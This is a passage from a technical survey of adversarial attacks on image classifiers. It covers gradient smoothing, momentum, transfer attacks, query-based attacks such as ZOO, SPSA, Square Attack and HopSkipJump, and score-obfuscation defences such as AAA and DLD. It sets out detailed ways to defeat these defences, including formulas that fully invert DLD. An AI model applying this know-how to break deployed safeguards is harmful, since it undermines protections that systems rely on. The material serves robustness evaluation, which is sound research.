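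$$\hat g_{\text{grad}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \nabla L(\delta + u_i), \qquad \hat g_{\text{value}} = \frac{1}{m\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^m \big[L(\delta + u_i) - L(\delta)\big]\,u_i .$$

There are two ways to estimate the gradient of the smoothed loss. The first averages the gradients at the sampled points. The second needs no gradients. It multiplies each change in the loss by the noise that caused it, so noise that raised the loss shifts the estimate in that noise's direction. Subtracting $L(\delta)$, the loss without noise, makes the estimate vary less without changing its average.

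On a Lipschitz surface, both estimates average to $\nabla L_\sigma$. On the one-pixel staircase from earlier, every sampled gradient is zero, so $\hat g_{\text{grad}}$ is zero for any number of samples. But the sampled points land on different stairs, and $\hat g_{\text{value}}$ reflects the difference in height. With $\sigma = 0.004$, about the width of one stair, it averages to 1, the overall slope of the staircase.

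A single jump can make the two estimates point in opposite directions. The earlier loss equals $-\delta$ up to $\delta = 0.01$ and $2 - \delta$ beyond it. At $\delta = 0$, with the same $\sigma$, the smoothed loss has a slope of about 7.8, which points towards the jump, while averaging gradients gives −1, which points away from it.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) proved in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that when a function has jumps, averaging its gradients at nearby points gives a biased estimate of the smoothed function's gradient, but averaging its values weighted by the noise does not. They studied robot control, where contact between objects makes the objective jump, but the same mathematics applies to image classifiers. In their simplest example, a function that steps from 0 to 1, every sampled gradient is zero even though the smoothed function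 has a slope. Agreement among the samples therefore doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp removes the bias in theory, but Suh and colleagues showed that the bias can persist in practice. If the jump above becomes a ramp 0.001 wide, only about 0.3% of the sampled points land on it. An attacker who samples 16 points will miss the ramp about 95% of the time and get a slope of −1 at every point. The average is accurate only with enough samples to include some from the ramp, where the slope is about 2,000.

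Attackers often average gradients instead of estimating slopes from loss values, because estimates from loss values get noisier as the number of pixels grows. Suppose the loss is the sum of 3,072 pixel values. A single gradient gives the exact slope for every pixel. With loss values, changes in the other pixels hide each pixel's own effect, and the attacker needs about 3,000 samples before the signal is as large as the noise. If the loss also has a separate ripple in each pixel, averaging gradients makes the signal as large as the noise with about 50 samples.

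An attacker could also combine the two estimates. Suh and colleagues propose a weighted combination for control problems. They include a safeguard so that the weights don't depend on sample variance alone, because averaged gradients can have low variance and still be wrong. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) revisits the same trade-off between bias and variance.

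### How wide the cloud should be

Smoothing multiplies a ripple of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$ and leaves a straight-line trend unchanged. For the loss $\delta + 0.01\sin(1000\,\delta)$, the result depends sharply on $\sigma$:

| $\sigma$ | Largest slope due to the ripple | Range of the total slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | −9 to 11 |
| 0.001 | 6.1 | −5.1 to 7.1 |
| 0.002 | 1.4 | −0.4 to 2.4 |
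| 0.003 | 0.11 | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.997 to 1.003 |

The wrong signs disappear once $\sigma$ is about a third of the ripple's length. With the exact smoothed gradient at $\sigma = 0.004$, PGD reaches the far end of the range in four steps of 2/255. The loss there is 0.0309, enough to flip the label in the earlier example, where ordinary PGD got stuck. Estimating the smoothed gradient from samples is less reliable. Averaging 16 gradients gives the right sign about 71% of the time, and averaging 100 gives it about 92%.

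If $\sigma$ is too small, the sampled images lie on the same ripple or plateau as the current image. If it is too large, they no longer resemble the current image, and averaging can flatten a high region that is narrower than the spread of the samples.

The best noise level in practice can be surprisingly large. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, settled on 0.05 for normalised images. If that means pixel values from 0 to 1, the typical noise pattern has a Euclidean length of 2.8, compared with 1.74 for the longest perturbation allowed at 8/255. The noise can exceed this limit because the attacker uses the noisy images only to measure the slope, not as adversarial examples.

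### An attack on six rough defences

Eustratiadis and colleagues added smoothing to PGD and called the result WT-PGD. It differs from ordinary PGD only in the gradient it uses. Each step has size 0.01 and follows the sign of the average gradient over 16 noisy copies of the current image. If the defence is random, the attack also averages over 16 draws of the model for each copy, so each step uses 256 gradients.

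The researchers tried the averaging on six defences whose loss surfaces looked rough when plotted. Four add random noise inside the network. Parametric noise injection learns the strength of the noise, Learn2Perturb learns a separate strength for each parameter, SE-SNN adds noise only to the next-to-last layer, and weight-covariance alignment adds noise that is correlated between units. The other two, k-WTA and the anti-adversary layer, are deterministic. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

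| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | WT-PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | WT-PGD, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parametric noise injection | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-WTA | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

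Smoothing lowers accuracy in every row. At 100 steps, weight-covariance alignment has the largest drop, 21 percentage points. The same four researchers had proposed this defence a year earlier. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell from 39.0% to 10.8%.

But each smoothed step uses 16 times as many sampled points as an ordinary one, so a fairer comparison is between the two middle columns, where ordinary PGD visits 100 points in 100 steps and WT-PGD samples 160 in 10. There, smoothing is clearly better against k-WTA and somewhat better against weight-covariance alignment. It makes almost no difference against the anti-adversary layer, and running PGD for longer works better against the other three defences. Much of those three defences' apparent robustness came from stopping the attack early. The tables also include no ordinary adversarially trained network, so they don't show how much accuracy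 the same extra computation removes when the surface is already smooth.

A stronger attack could lower these figures further. The earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues averaged 1,250 times as many gradients per step and left an adversarially trained k-WTA network with 0.16% accuracy. Going from 10 steps to 100 lowered k-WTA's accuracy under WT-PGD by only 2.4 points, so adding samples would probably have helped more than adding steps.

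### The anti-adversary layer

In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) proposed a layer that changes the image before classification. It takes two signed gradient steps that raise the classifier's confidence in the label it already predicts. The steps change direction abruptly where the predicted label changes, so the loss can jump there. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 79.21%.

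The layer is designed to leave the predicted label unchanged, so any perturbation that fools the original classifier also fools the defended one, as Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker can attack the original classifier and submit the result, which should bring accuracy back to about 60.5% without any smoothing. Alfarra and colleagues call this the least realistic setting and argue that resistance to query-based attacks matters more in deployment. Their white-box result nevertheless overstates robustness by nearly 19 points. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested a range of defences that run an optimisation at test time and found that none significantly improved on fixed ones.

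### Combining smoothing with EOT

The expected surface that EOT follows can itself be rough, and then even an accurate EOT gradient describes a feature too small to matter. An attacker facing a rough random model therefore needs both averages:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla L(\delta + u_i,\, \omega_j).$$

The two overlap if the model adds Gaussian noise to the pixels, because EOT then already averages over a cloud of nearby images.

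Eustratiadis and colleagues ran ten-step attacks on parametric noise injection and measured 50.6% accuracy with neither method, 49.1% with EOT alone, 48.7% with smoothing alone and 34.8% with both. They concluded that the methods complement each other. This is plausible in principle, but the experiment doesn't separate it from the effect of sample size, because the combined attack used 256 gradients per step and each method alone used 16. If the model draws new noise for each nearby image, smoothing alone averages over both the model's noise and the choice of image, but less precisely. Neither method alone matched the combination when raised to 32 samples, but that is an eighth of the gradients the combination used.

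### What the error bound covers

Eustratiadis and colleagues support their method with a theorem about the average of $m$ sampled losses, $\hat L_\sigma$. If the loss is Lipschitz with constant $K$ and the image has $d$ pixel values, then with probability at least $1 - p$,

$$\big\lvert \hat L_\sigma - L_\sigma\big\rvert \le K\sigma\sqrt{\frac{4d\ln(1/p)}{m}} + \frac{2K\ln(1/p)}{3m}.$$

The bound is infinite for a k-WTA network and for a classifier with an anti-adversary layer that makes its loss jump, because neither has a finite Lipschitz constant $K$. It is too loose to help with the other four defences. With $\sigma = 0.05$, $m = 16$, $d = 3{,}072$ and $p = 0.05$, the bound on the error is about $2.5K$. Moving from the original image to any other point in the box changes a Lipschitz loss by at most $1.74K$, so the bound is larger than any increase in loss the attack could achieve.

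The smoothed loss can be estimated even when the loss has jumps. If the loss always lies between 0 and $B$, a standard inequality puts the error from 16 samples below $0.34B$ with 95% probability. But this bound and the theorem both concern the value of the loss, while WT-PGD follows its gradient. On the staircase, the averaged gradient has no sampling error but is still wrong. Like the earlier attack on k-WTA, WT-PGD therefore relies on the slopes between the jumps, which the theorem doesn't address.

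### Carrying on over the bumps

Momentum averages along the attacker's path instead of around a point. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla L(\delta_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(\delta_t)\rVert_1}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

On the one-pixel ripple, ordinary PGD turned back at 4/255, where the slope is −9. With $\mu = 1$, the running total goes from 0 to 1 to 2, then back to 1 at that point. It is still positive, so the attacker moves on to 6/255 and then to the end of the range. This takes four gradients, although a worse starting point could need more.

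A larger starting budget also helps the attacker get past bumps. Suppose the attacker begins with a budget of 24/255 and takes steps of 6/255, so that each step is nearly four ripples long. The search soon alternates between 6/255 and 12/255. When the attacker returns to the true budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, the search reaches the far end from either point. The final image has to lie inside the original box, so the attacker must project it back before counting it as a success.

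Smoothing can still strengthen attacks that use these methods. Eustratiadis and colleagues added it to an attack that uses Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum that computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point. This lowered k-WTA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.3% to 43.0%.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *MUTEN*, average over altered copies of the model instead of noisy copies of the image. Each copy has 1% to 4% of its weights or units changed at random, without retraining. On an undefended VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, adding one copy raised PGD's success rate by 32 percentage points at 8/255, and adding ten raised it by 43. PGD normally defeats undefended networks, so its low success rate without the added copies suggests saturated outputs. Guo and colleagues point to vanishing gradients in deep networks, which the margin loss might remedy with less computation.

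### Roughness and transfer

Small bumps in the loss surface can weaken a transfer attack even when they are too slight to stop a white-box attack. The loss surfaces of two accurate classifiers should have a similar broad shape, but their small bumps differ. An attack that follows the surrogate's bumps wastes part of its perturbation budget on features that the target doesn't share.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested smoothing on ordinary ImageNet networks. They split a surrogate network's gradient into the direction of the smoothed gradient, averaged over nearby images, and the remainder. A small move in either direction fooled the surrogate. On a second network, a small move in the smoothed direction changed the label, but even a large move along the remainder did not.

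Their attack, which they call variance-reduced, takes the same kind of averaged-gradient step as WT-PGD and predates it by four years. They compared it with the ordinary iterative attack at a budget of 15/255. The figures are the share of images that fooled the target:

| Surrogate and target | Ordinary, 5 gradients | Ordinary, 100 gradients | Smoothed, 100 gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 58.7% | 62.2% | 82.2% |
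| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 15.9% | 24.1% | 49.2% |

The smoothed attack used its 100 gradients for five steps with 20 samples each. The first column shows results for the same five-step schedule without smoothing, so neither the extra computation nor the longer steps can explain most of the gain. This is stronger evidence that smoothing itself helps than the white-box comparison, where the smoothed attack always used more gradients per step.

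Combining momentum and smoothing also works better here than using either alone. When attacks were transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-18, momentum alone succeeded on 72.7% of images, smoothing alone on 84.5% and both on 91.1%. The best $\sigma$ was about 15/255 for one surrogate and 20/255 for another, again at least as large as the perturbation budget.

Later transfer attacks build on the same idea. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) adjusts the attack based on how gradients vary around the image. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves that adding Gaussian noise to the input makes the averaged gradient change more slowly, and that other smooth noise distributions can do the same. It links better transfer to a steadier attack direction between steps.

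## Query-based attacks on rough surfaces

An attacker who sees only a model's outputs has to search using loss values or labels. Such attacks often succeed on masked models because they only run the classifier forwards, so they don't need to backpropagate through a rounding step or a long purifier. The attacker compares the outputs for two images a finite distance apart, and can choose that distance. These attacks work less well when the outputs are random, coarse or deliberately falsified, and they run the model far more often than PGD does.

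### Choosing the distance

The simplest estimate of a slope is the central difference, which compares the loss a distance $h$ to either side:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\delta+h)-L(\delta-h)}{2h}.$$

For the one-pixel ripple $L(\delta) = \delta + 0.01\sin(1000\,\delta)$, whose trend has a slope of 1, this works out as

$$\hat g = 1 + \frac{0.01\,\sin(1000h)}{h}\,\cos(1000\,\delta).$$

With $h = 0.001$, the second term reaches 8.4, and the estimate has the wrong sign at 46% of all points, which is hardly better than the gradient. With $h = 0.01$, the second term never exceeds 0.54, so the estimate always has the right sign.

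A ripple of height $a$ can shift the estimate by at most $a/h$, whatever its frequency. The smaller, faster ripple from earlier, $0.0001\sin(100{,}000\,\delta)$, distorted the gradient just as much, but it shifts a central difference with $h = 0.001$ by at most 0.1. The attacker can't keep increasing $h$, because comparing points that are far apart misses narrow peaks between them.

Noise in the scores is another reason to avoid a small $h$. If each score carries independent noise of variance $s^2$, the difference between two scores has variance $2s^2$, and dividing by $2h$ gives

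$$\text{added variance} = \frac{2s^2}{(2h)^2} = \frac{s^2}{2h^2}.$$

Averaging $k$ pairs of queries divides this variance by $k$. Making $h$ ten times smaller therefore requires a hundred times as many queries for the same precision. The table shows the ripple's effect without noise and, separately, the standard deviation that noise with $s = 0.01$ would add.

| $h$ | In 8-bit steps | Estimated slope | Wrong sign | Added by noise |
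| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | −7.4 to 9.4 | 46% | 7.1 |
| 0.0039 | 1 | −0.8 to 2.8 | 31% | 1.8 |
| 0.0078 | 2 | −0.3 to 2.3 | 21% | 0.9 |
| 0.0100 | 2.55 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 0.0118 | 3 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0% | 0.6 |

Suppose the model rounds its scores to two decimals. If the unrounded score follows a straight line with a slope of 1 and $h = 0.001$, the scores $h$ to either side of the input differ by 0.002. After rounding, they are equal 80% of the time, which gives an estimated slope of 0, and otherwise differ by 0.01, which gives an estimate of 5. With $h = 0.01$, rounding shifts the estimate by less than 0.5. Rounding never swaps the order of two scores, so it can hide a trend but can't reverse it.

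Rounding probabilities to two decimal places also flattens the surface around confident predictions. Once the correct label's probability passes 0.995, the model outputs 1.00 for it and 0.00 for every other label, and small changes to the image leave the output unchanged. If just one other label is plausible, a logit lead of only 5.3 is enough for this to happen.

If the model accepts only 8-bit images, pixel values change in steps of 1/255. Any $h$ below half a step rounds back to the original pixel value, so both queries submit the same image. The smallest usable $h$ is one step, at which the ripple still gives the wrong sign at nearly a third of all points. An $h$ of three steps is large enough to overcome the ripple.

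### From one pixel to thousands

ZOO (zeroth-order optimization), which Chen and colleagues published in 2017, applies the central difference to one pixel value at a time. A full gradient takes two queries per value, which is 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 300,000 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. ZOO therefore updates only some of the values at each step, and can search over a coarser version of the image first. Its loss uses the logarithms of the probabilities because trained networks often give nearly all the probability to one label.

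One version of ZOO also estimates the curvature and, where it is positive, divides the slope estimate by it. A ripple distorts the curvature estimate much more than the slope estimate. On the one-pixel example with $h = 0.01$, the curvature estimate reaches 368 in magnitude, although the trend has no curvature, and dividing the slope by 368 would make the attacker's step very small.

Natural evolution strategies, or NES, changes every pixel value at once. The attacker draws a random pattern $u$ from a bell curve, submits the image with $\sigma u$ added and with $\sigma u$ subtracted, and multiplies the difference in loss by $u$:

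$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[L(\delta+\sigma u_i)-L(\delta-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

This is a two-sided form of the smoothed-loss estimate from the previous section. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with $\hat g$ in place of the gradient.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, works in almost the same way, but its random patterns $v$ contain only +1 and −1. For example, three pixels on a flat, tilted surface might have true slopes of 3, −1 and 0.5. The pattern (+1, +1, −1) gives a central difference of 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and multiplying by the pattern gives slopes of 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, so two of the three signs are wrong. The pattern (+1, −1, +1) gives a difference of 4.5 and slopes of 4.5, −4.5 and 4.5. The average of the two estimates is 3, −1.5 and 1.5, which has every sign right. With thousands of pixels, getting the signs right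 takes many more patterns.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used SPSA to test whether defences were robust or only hard to attack. They chose it partly because random finite steps can, under suitable conditions, move a search past local optima to the global one, though they acknowledged that neural networks don't strictly meet those conditions. They also tried NES and ZOO as alternatives, and thought the choice between such methods mattered relatively little.

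| Defence | Budget | Earlier type of attack | SPSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 2/255 | 15% (transfer) | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75% (transfer) | 10% |
| PGD adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 47% (PGD) | 51% |

SPSA did not need a differentiable approximation of the JPEG rounding or of PixelDefend's long search. Its result on PixelDefend is close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues reached with BPDA, although the two groups used different implementations. The attack required a lot of computation because every query ran the whole purifier, and Uesato and colleagues warned that a longer attack might find more adversarial examples.

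The adversarially trained network in the last row is a useful control. SPSA did slightly worse than PGD on it, and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. If PGD had missed many adversarial examples because the network's gradients were misleading, SPSA should have found more of them, since it does not use those gradients.

### Random search

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, doesn't estimate a slope at all. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, each of which raises or lowers a colour by the whole perturbation budget. It then repeats four steps:

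1. Pick a square at a random position in the image.
2. For each colour, choose at random whether to raise or lower that colour throughout the square by the full budget.
3. Submit the changed image and compute the margin between the correct label's score and its strongest rival's.
4. Keep the change if the margin has shrunk, and otherwise discard it.

The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Each attempt costs one query.

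Small bumps in the loss are unlikely to mislead the attack because its moves are large. Except where clipped at black or white, every pixel value sits at one end of its allowed range. On the one-pixel ripple, the attacker compares a loss of −0.031 at the lower end with 0.031 at the upper end and picks the upper end. The attacker makes the same choice on the staircase. On the earlier loss that jumps by 2 at $\delta = 0.01$, the gradient led away from the jump, but the attacker compares 0.03 with 1.97 and again picks the upper end. The search can still fail on a real network if the squares that would help are rare or if helpful changes work only in combination.

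Random scores cause a subtler problem, because the attacker can mistake a lucky reading for progress. Suppose the correct label leads by 1.0, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker tries 100 changes that make no difference. The lowest reading will be about 0.75, and the attacker will keep it as the value to beat. A change that truly lowers the lead to 0.9 then has only a 7% chance of giving a lower reading. The attacker can avoid this by measuring the current image again before each comparison, or by averaging several queries for both images.

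### Searching with labels alone

With labels alone, the attacker faces a step function, so small changes to the image usually reveal nothing. In work published in 2019, Cheng and colleagues got round this by searching over directions and measuring how far the label holds in each:

$$D(\theta) = \min\{\lambda > 0 : \text{the label at } x+\lambda\theta \text{ is wrong}\}.$$

For example, suppose a classifier for two-pixel images changes its label when $3\delta_1 + \delta_2$ exceeds 0.1. In the direction (1, −1), each unit of distance adds 2 to the sum, so the label flips at a distance of 0.05. In the direction (1, 1), it flips at 0.025, which is within a budget of 8/255, or 0.031. The label near the original image is the same in both directions, but the attacker can tell which direction is better by comparing the distances.

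The attacker measures the distance by binary search, starting with one correctly labeled point and one misclassified point. Each step queries the midpoint and replaces whichever end has the same label. Ten queries shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024. If the label in the ripple example flips at a loss of 0.03, a binary search between 0 and 8/255 converges to the edge of the misclassified region at 0.0256, without using a slope.

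Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise. At each step, the attacker moves in a random direction that keeps roughly the same distance from the original photograph, then moves slightly closer to it. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image. If most attempts fail, the attacker shortens the steps. The image gradually comes to resemble the original but is still misclassified.

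HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, makes better use of each label. The attacker first uses binary search to find a point on the boundary, then submits many small random changes $u_i$ around it. Writing $\phi_i = 1$ if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, the average

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\phi_i\,u_i$$

points, on average, straight across the boundary into the wrong region. (The full method also corrects for an uneven split between right and wrong labels.) The attacker jumps that way, halving the jump if it lands on a correct label, and runs another binary search back towards the original image. On a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, 100 labels give a direction whose cosine with the best one is about 0.14, while 1,000 labels raise it to about 0.41.

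Bumps in the loss that don't change the label don't affect these methods, but the boundary can also be rough. If the misclassified region consists of small islands, a slight change in direction can miss an island and make $D$ jump. Binary search can also miss the nearest crossing if there are several. Storing images in 8 bits adds plateaus. For example, if every pixel moves by the same amount, distances of 6.2 and 6.8 steps may both be measured as 7.

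Random labels do more damage. If each answer in a binary search has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten answers in a ten-step search are correct only 35% of the time. Taking the majority of three queries at each point raises this to 75% but triples the number of queries. Answers near the boundary are even less reliable, and HopSkipJump makes most of its queries there.

### Results on k-WTA and other rough defences

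Query attacks don't always succeed on rough surfaces. Eustratiadis and colleagues ran 100 iterations of the version of ZOO that estimates curvature against the six defences they had tested smoothed PGD on. They also smoothed ZOO by averaging its updates over 16 noisy copies of the image, and over 16 draws of the model where the defence was random. The table gives accuracy under attack with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a larger network on Imagenette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet.

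| Defence | CIFAR-10, ZOO | CIFAR-10, smoothed ZOO | Imagenette, ZOO | Imagenette, smoothed ZOO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parametric noise injection | 62.1% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| Learn2Perturb | 63.7% | 56.1% | 65.8% | 54.3% |
| SE-SNN | 59.4% | 44.3% | 49.8% | 37.6% |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 70.9% | 64.8% | 72.3% | 61.9% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 74.1% | 66.5% | 77.9% | 60.6% |
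| k-WTA | 70.2% | 64.5% | 70.1% | 53.7% |

On CIFAR-10, k-WTA kept 70.2% accuracy under ZOO but only 48.2% under 100-step PGD. Even smoothed ZOO was much weaker than PGD with ordinary gradients. An evaluator who relied on ZOO to rule out masking would have reached the wrong conclusion. The ripple suggests one reason, which is that roughness inflates the curvature, and this version of ZOO takes smaller steps when the curvature is larger. The gain from smoothing is hard to interpret because each smoothed update used at least 16 times as many queries. Running ordinary ZOO for 16 times as long might have helped just as much.

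In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) attacked k-WTA and eight other defences with the substitute-network attack of Papernot and colleagues, which trains a surrogate on the labels that the defended model gives to training images. They left out score-based and boundary attacks because even slight randomness can stop such attacks. Between training rounds, the substitute-network attack doubles its image set by adding altered copies. Four rounds starting from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take about 400,000 queries, but the attacker can then use the surrogate against any number of images.

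The table gives accuracy under the momentum attack, for attackers who start with different shares of the training images.

| Share of training images | Undefended ResNet-56 | k-WTA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

The k-WTA network did worse than the undefended one at every level. Mahmood and colleagues attribute this to its slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images, which came from using different software. But that gap was only 5.3 percentage points, and the gap under attack reached 25.8, so something else must have contributed. When the attacker trained the surrogate on the original labels and made no queries, k-WTA's accuracy was 38.5%. The queries therefore made the transfer attack much stronger, which fits the earlier objection that a weak transfer attack can't rule out masking.

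Seven of the nine defences improved on the undefended network by less than 25 points against the attacker with all the CIFAR-10 training images. Buffer Zones had the largest gain, 66.7 points, but lost 17.1 points on unaltered images. It uses eight classifiers, each applying a different secret transformation, and rejects any image on which they disagree. A rejected image gives the attacker no label for training the surrogate.

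### Noise aimed at the searcher

Some defences target query attacks specifically and make no claim to stop anyone with access to the gradients. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, added Gaussian noise to the probabilities that the model returns. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, the chance that a given rival overtakes the top label is

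$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two probabilities. (The paper divides by a variance here, presumably a slip.) With $s = 0.01$, a lead of 0.1 is safe, while a lead of 0.02 reverses about 8% of the time. Confident predictions hardly suffer.

Without the noise, an attack with NES succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images tested. Its success rate fell to 73% with a noise variance of 0.0001 and to 2% with a variance of 0.01. ZOO failed even at a variance of 0.000001. Khan and colleagues then let the attacker average up to 100 samples and run twice as many iterations. Averaging made a white-box attack work again but didn't help ZOO.

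The noise formula explains much of that failure. ZOO's published setting is $h = 0.0001$, so noise with a variance of $10^{-6}$ adds a standard deviation of about 7 to each estimated slope of a probability. Averaging 100 samples reduces this to 0.7, which is still very large for the effect of one pixel. Raising $h$ to 0.01 would cut the variance 10,000-fold without extra queries, so an experiment that keeps $h$ tiny can't show that output noise defeats an attacker who adapts.

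The logarithm in ZOO's loss causes another problem, which a larger $h$ doesn't fix. If a rival class has a probability of 0.001 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the reported probability is negative, and so has no logarithm, 46% of the time. The attacker can average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, but needs 100 queries just to reduce the noise to the size of the probability itself. Output noise therefore protects confident predictions best. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that it doesn't protect against transfer attacks.

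Other defences add noise to the pixels instead. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\nu$ and the surface is nearly linear, with a gradient of length $\lVert g\rVert$. Each score then varies by about $\nu\lVert g\rVert$. An attacker who adds and subtracts $h$ times a random pattern typically changes the score by $2h\lVert g\rVert$, while the noise in the difference is $\sqrt2\,\nu\lVert g\rVert$. The change is larger than the noise once $h$ exceeds about $0.7\nu$, however steep the surface is. The defender can raise $\nu$, but this lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

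*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) measured how well averaging works in a complete attack by running Square Attack with EOT on a ResNet-18 and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack ran for up to 1,000 iterations, so averaging five outputs per iteration required up to 5,000 queries and averaging ten required up to 10,000. It succeeded on almost 80% of images against input noise, and on about 70% against output noise and against noise in the network's internal features.

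The paper's own defence multiplies all the logits by a random factor at each call, which never changes the label. It reports that this still lowers the attacker's success rate by at least about 45%, and by more when the factor varies over a wider range. But averaging isn't the natural reply to a common factor. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the scaled logits, so the ratio

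$$\frac{\log p_1 - \log p_2}{\log p_1 - \log p_3}$$

doesn't depend on the factor. An attacker who sees three labels' probabilities at full precision can compute it from a single query. It is the same cancellation that makes the DLR loss independent of scale.

### Bending the scores

A defender can also mislead the search without randomness, by changing how the correct label's lead appears. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, or AAA, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022, divides the possible leads into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the order within each one. If the real lead is $\Delta$, the attacker sees

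$$\Delta' = 2\lfloor \Delta/\tau\rfloor\,\tau + \tau - \Delta .$$

Within an interval, a change that brings the image closer to misclassification increases the reported lead, so the attacker discards the change. But an attacker who knows about the reversal can look for changes that increase the reported lead. One who also knows $\tau$ can apply the formula again to recover the real lead.

The designers responded with AAA-sine. After simplification, its formula is

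$$\Delta' = \Delta + 0.7\,\tau\,\sin(2\pi\Delta/\tau),$$

which is the ripple again, this time in the score. The reported lead moves the wrong way over about 43% of each interval and the right way over the rest, so neither always minimizing nor always maximizing works.

In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) defeated much of this protection with an attack that minimizes the reported lead until a set number of attempts in a row bring no improvement, then maximizes it until progress stalls again, and keeps alternating. On ImageNet, this lowered accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Larger moves should also help, because the ripple can't reverse the order of two images whose real leads differ by more than $1.4\tau$.

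Their replacement, Dashed Line Defense or DLD, cuts each interval into narrow strips. Let $r$ be the real lead's position within its interval, from 0 to 1, and $k$ the number of whole intervals below it. Alternate strips make up a set $S$, and for a constant $c$ the reported lead is

$$\Delta' = \begin{cases} k\tau + c\tau + (1-c)\,r\tau & \text{if } r \in S,\\ k\tau + c\tau - c\,r\tau & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

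As the real lead falls, the reported lead falls in strips that belong to $S$ and rises in the strips between them. The table shows the three methods applied to a few real leads, with $\tau = 8$, $c = 0.3$ and strips a tenth of an interval wide.

| Real lead | AAA | AAA-sine | DLD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 | 5.2 | 7.33 | 4.36 |
| 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.59 | 4.22 |
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 7.60 | 1.80 |
| 1.8 | 6.2 | 7.33 | 1.86 |
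| 1.4 | 6.6 | 6.39 | 3.38 |

Fu and colleagues report that DLD kept higher accuracy than both AAA and random input noise on ImageNet, even under the worst of their adaptive attacks. They argue that the attacker can't tell which kind of strip a reported lead came from. That holds only while $\tau$ and $c$ are secret. Within an interval, the strips in $S$ always give values above $k\tau + c\tau$ and the others never do. Writing $q$ for the reported lead's position in its interval, the attacker can recover

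$$r = \begin{cases}(q-c)/(1-c) & \text{if } q \ge c,\\ (c-q)/c & \text{if } q < c.\end{cases}$$

For example, a reported lead of 3.38 has $q = 0.4225$, which gives $r = 0.175$ and a real lead of 1.4. An attacker who knows the two constants can therefore undo the defence completely and run any ordinary score-based attack. An attacker who doesn't know the constants could probably estimate them by changing an image gradually and recording where the reported lead jumps.

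AAA and DLD leave every label unchanged, so they don't affect $D(\theta)$, and Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump work exactly as they would without either defence. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to attacks that use scores.

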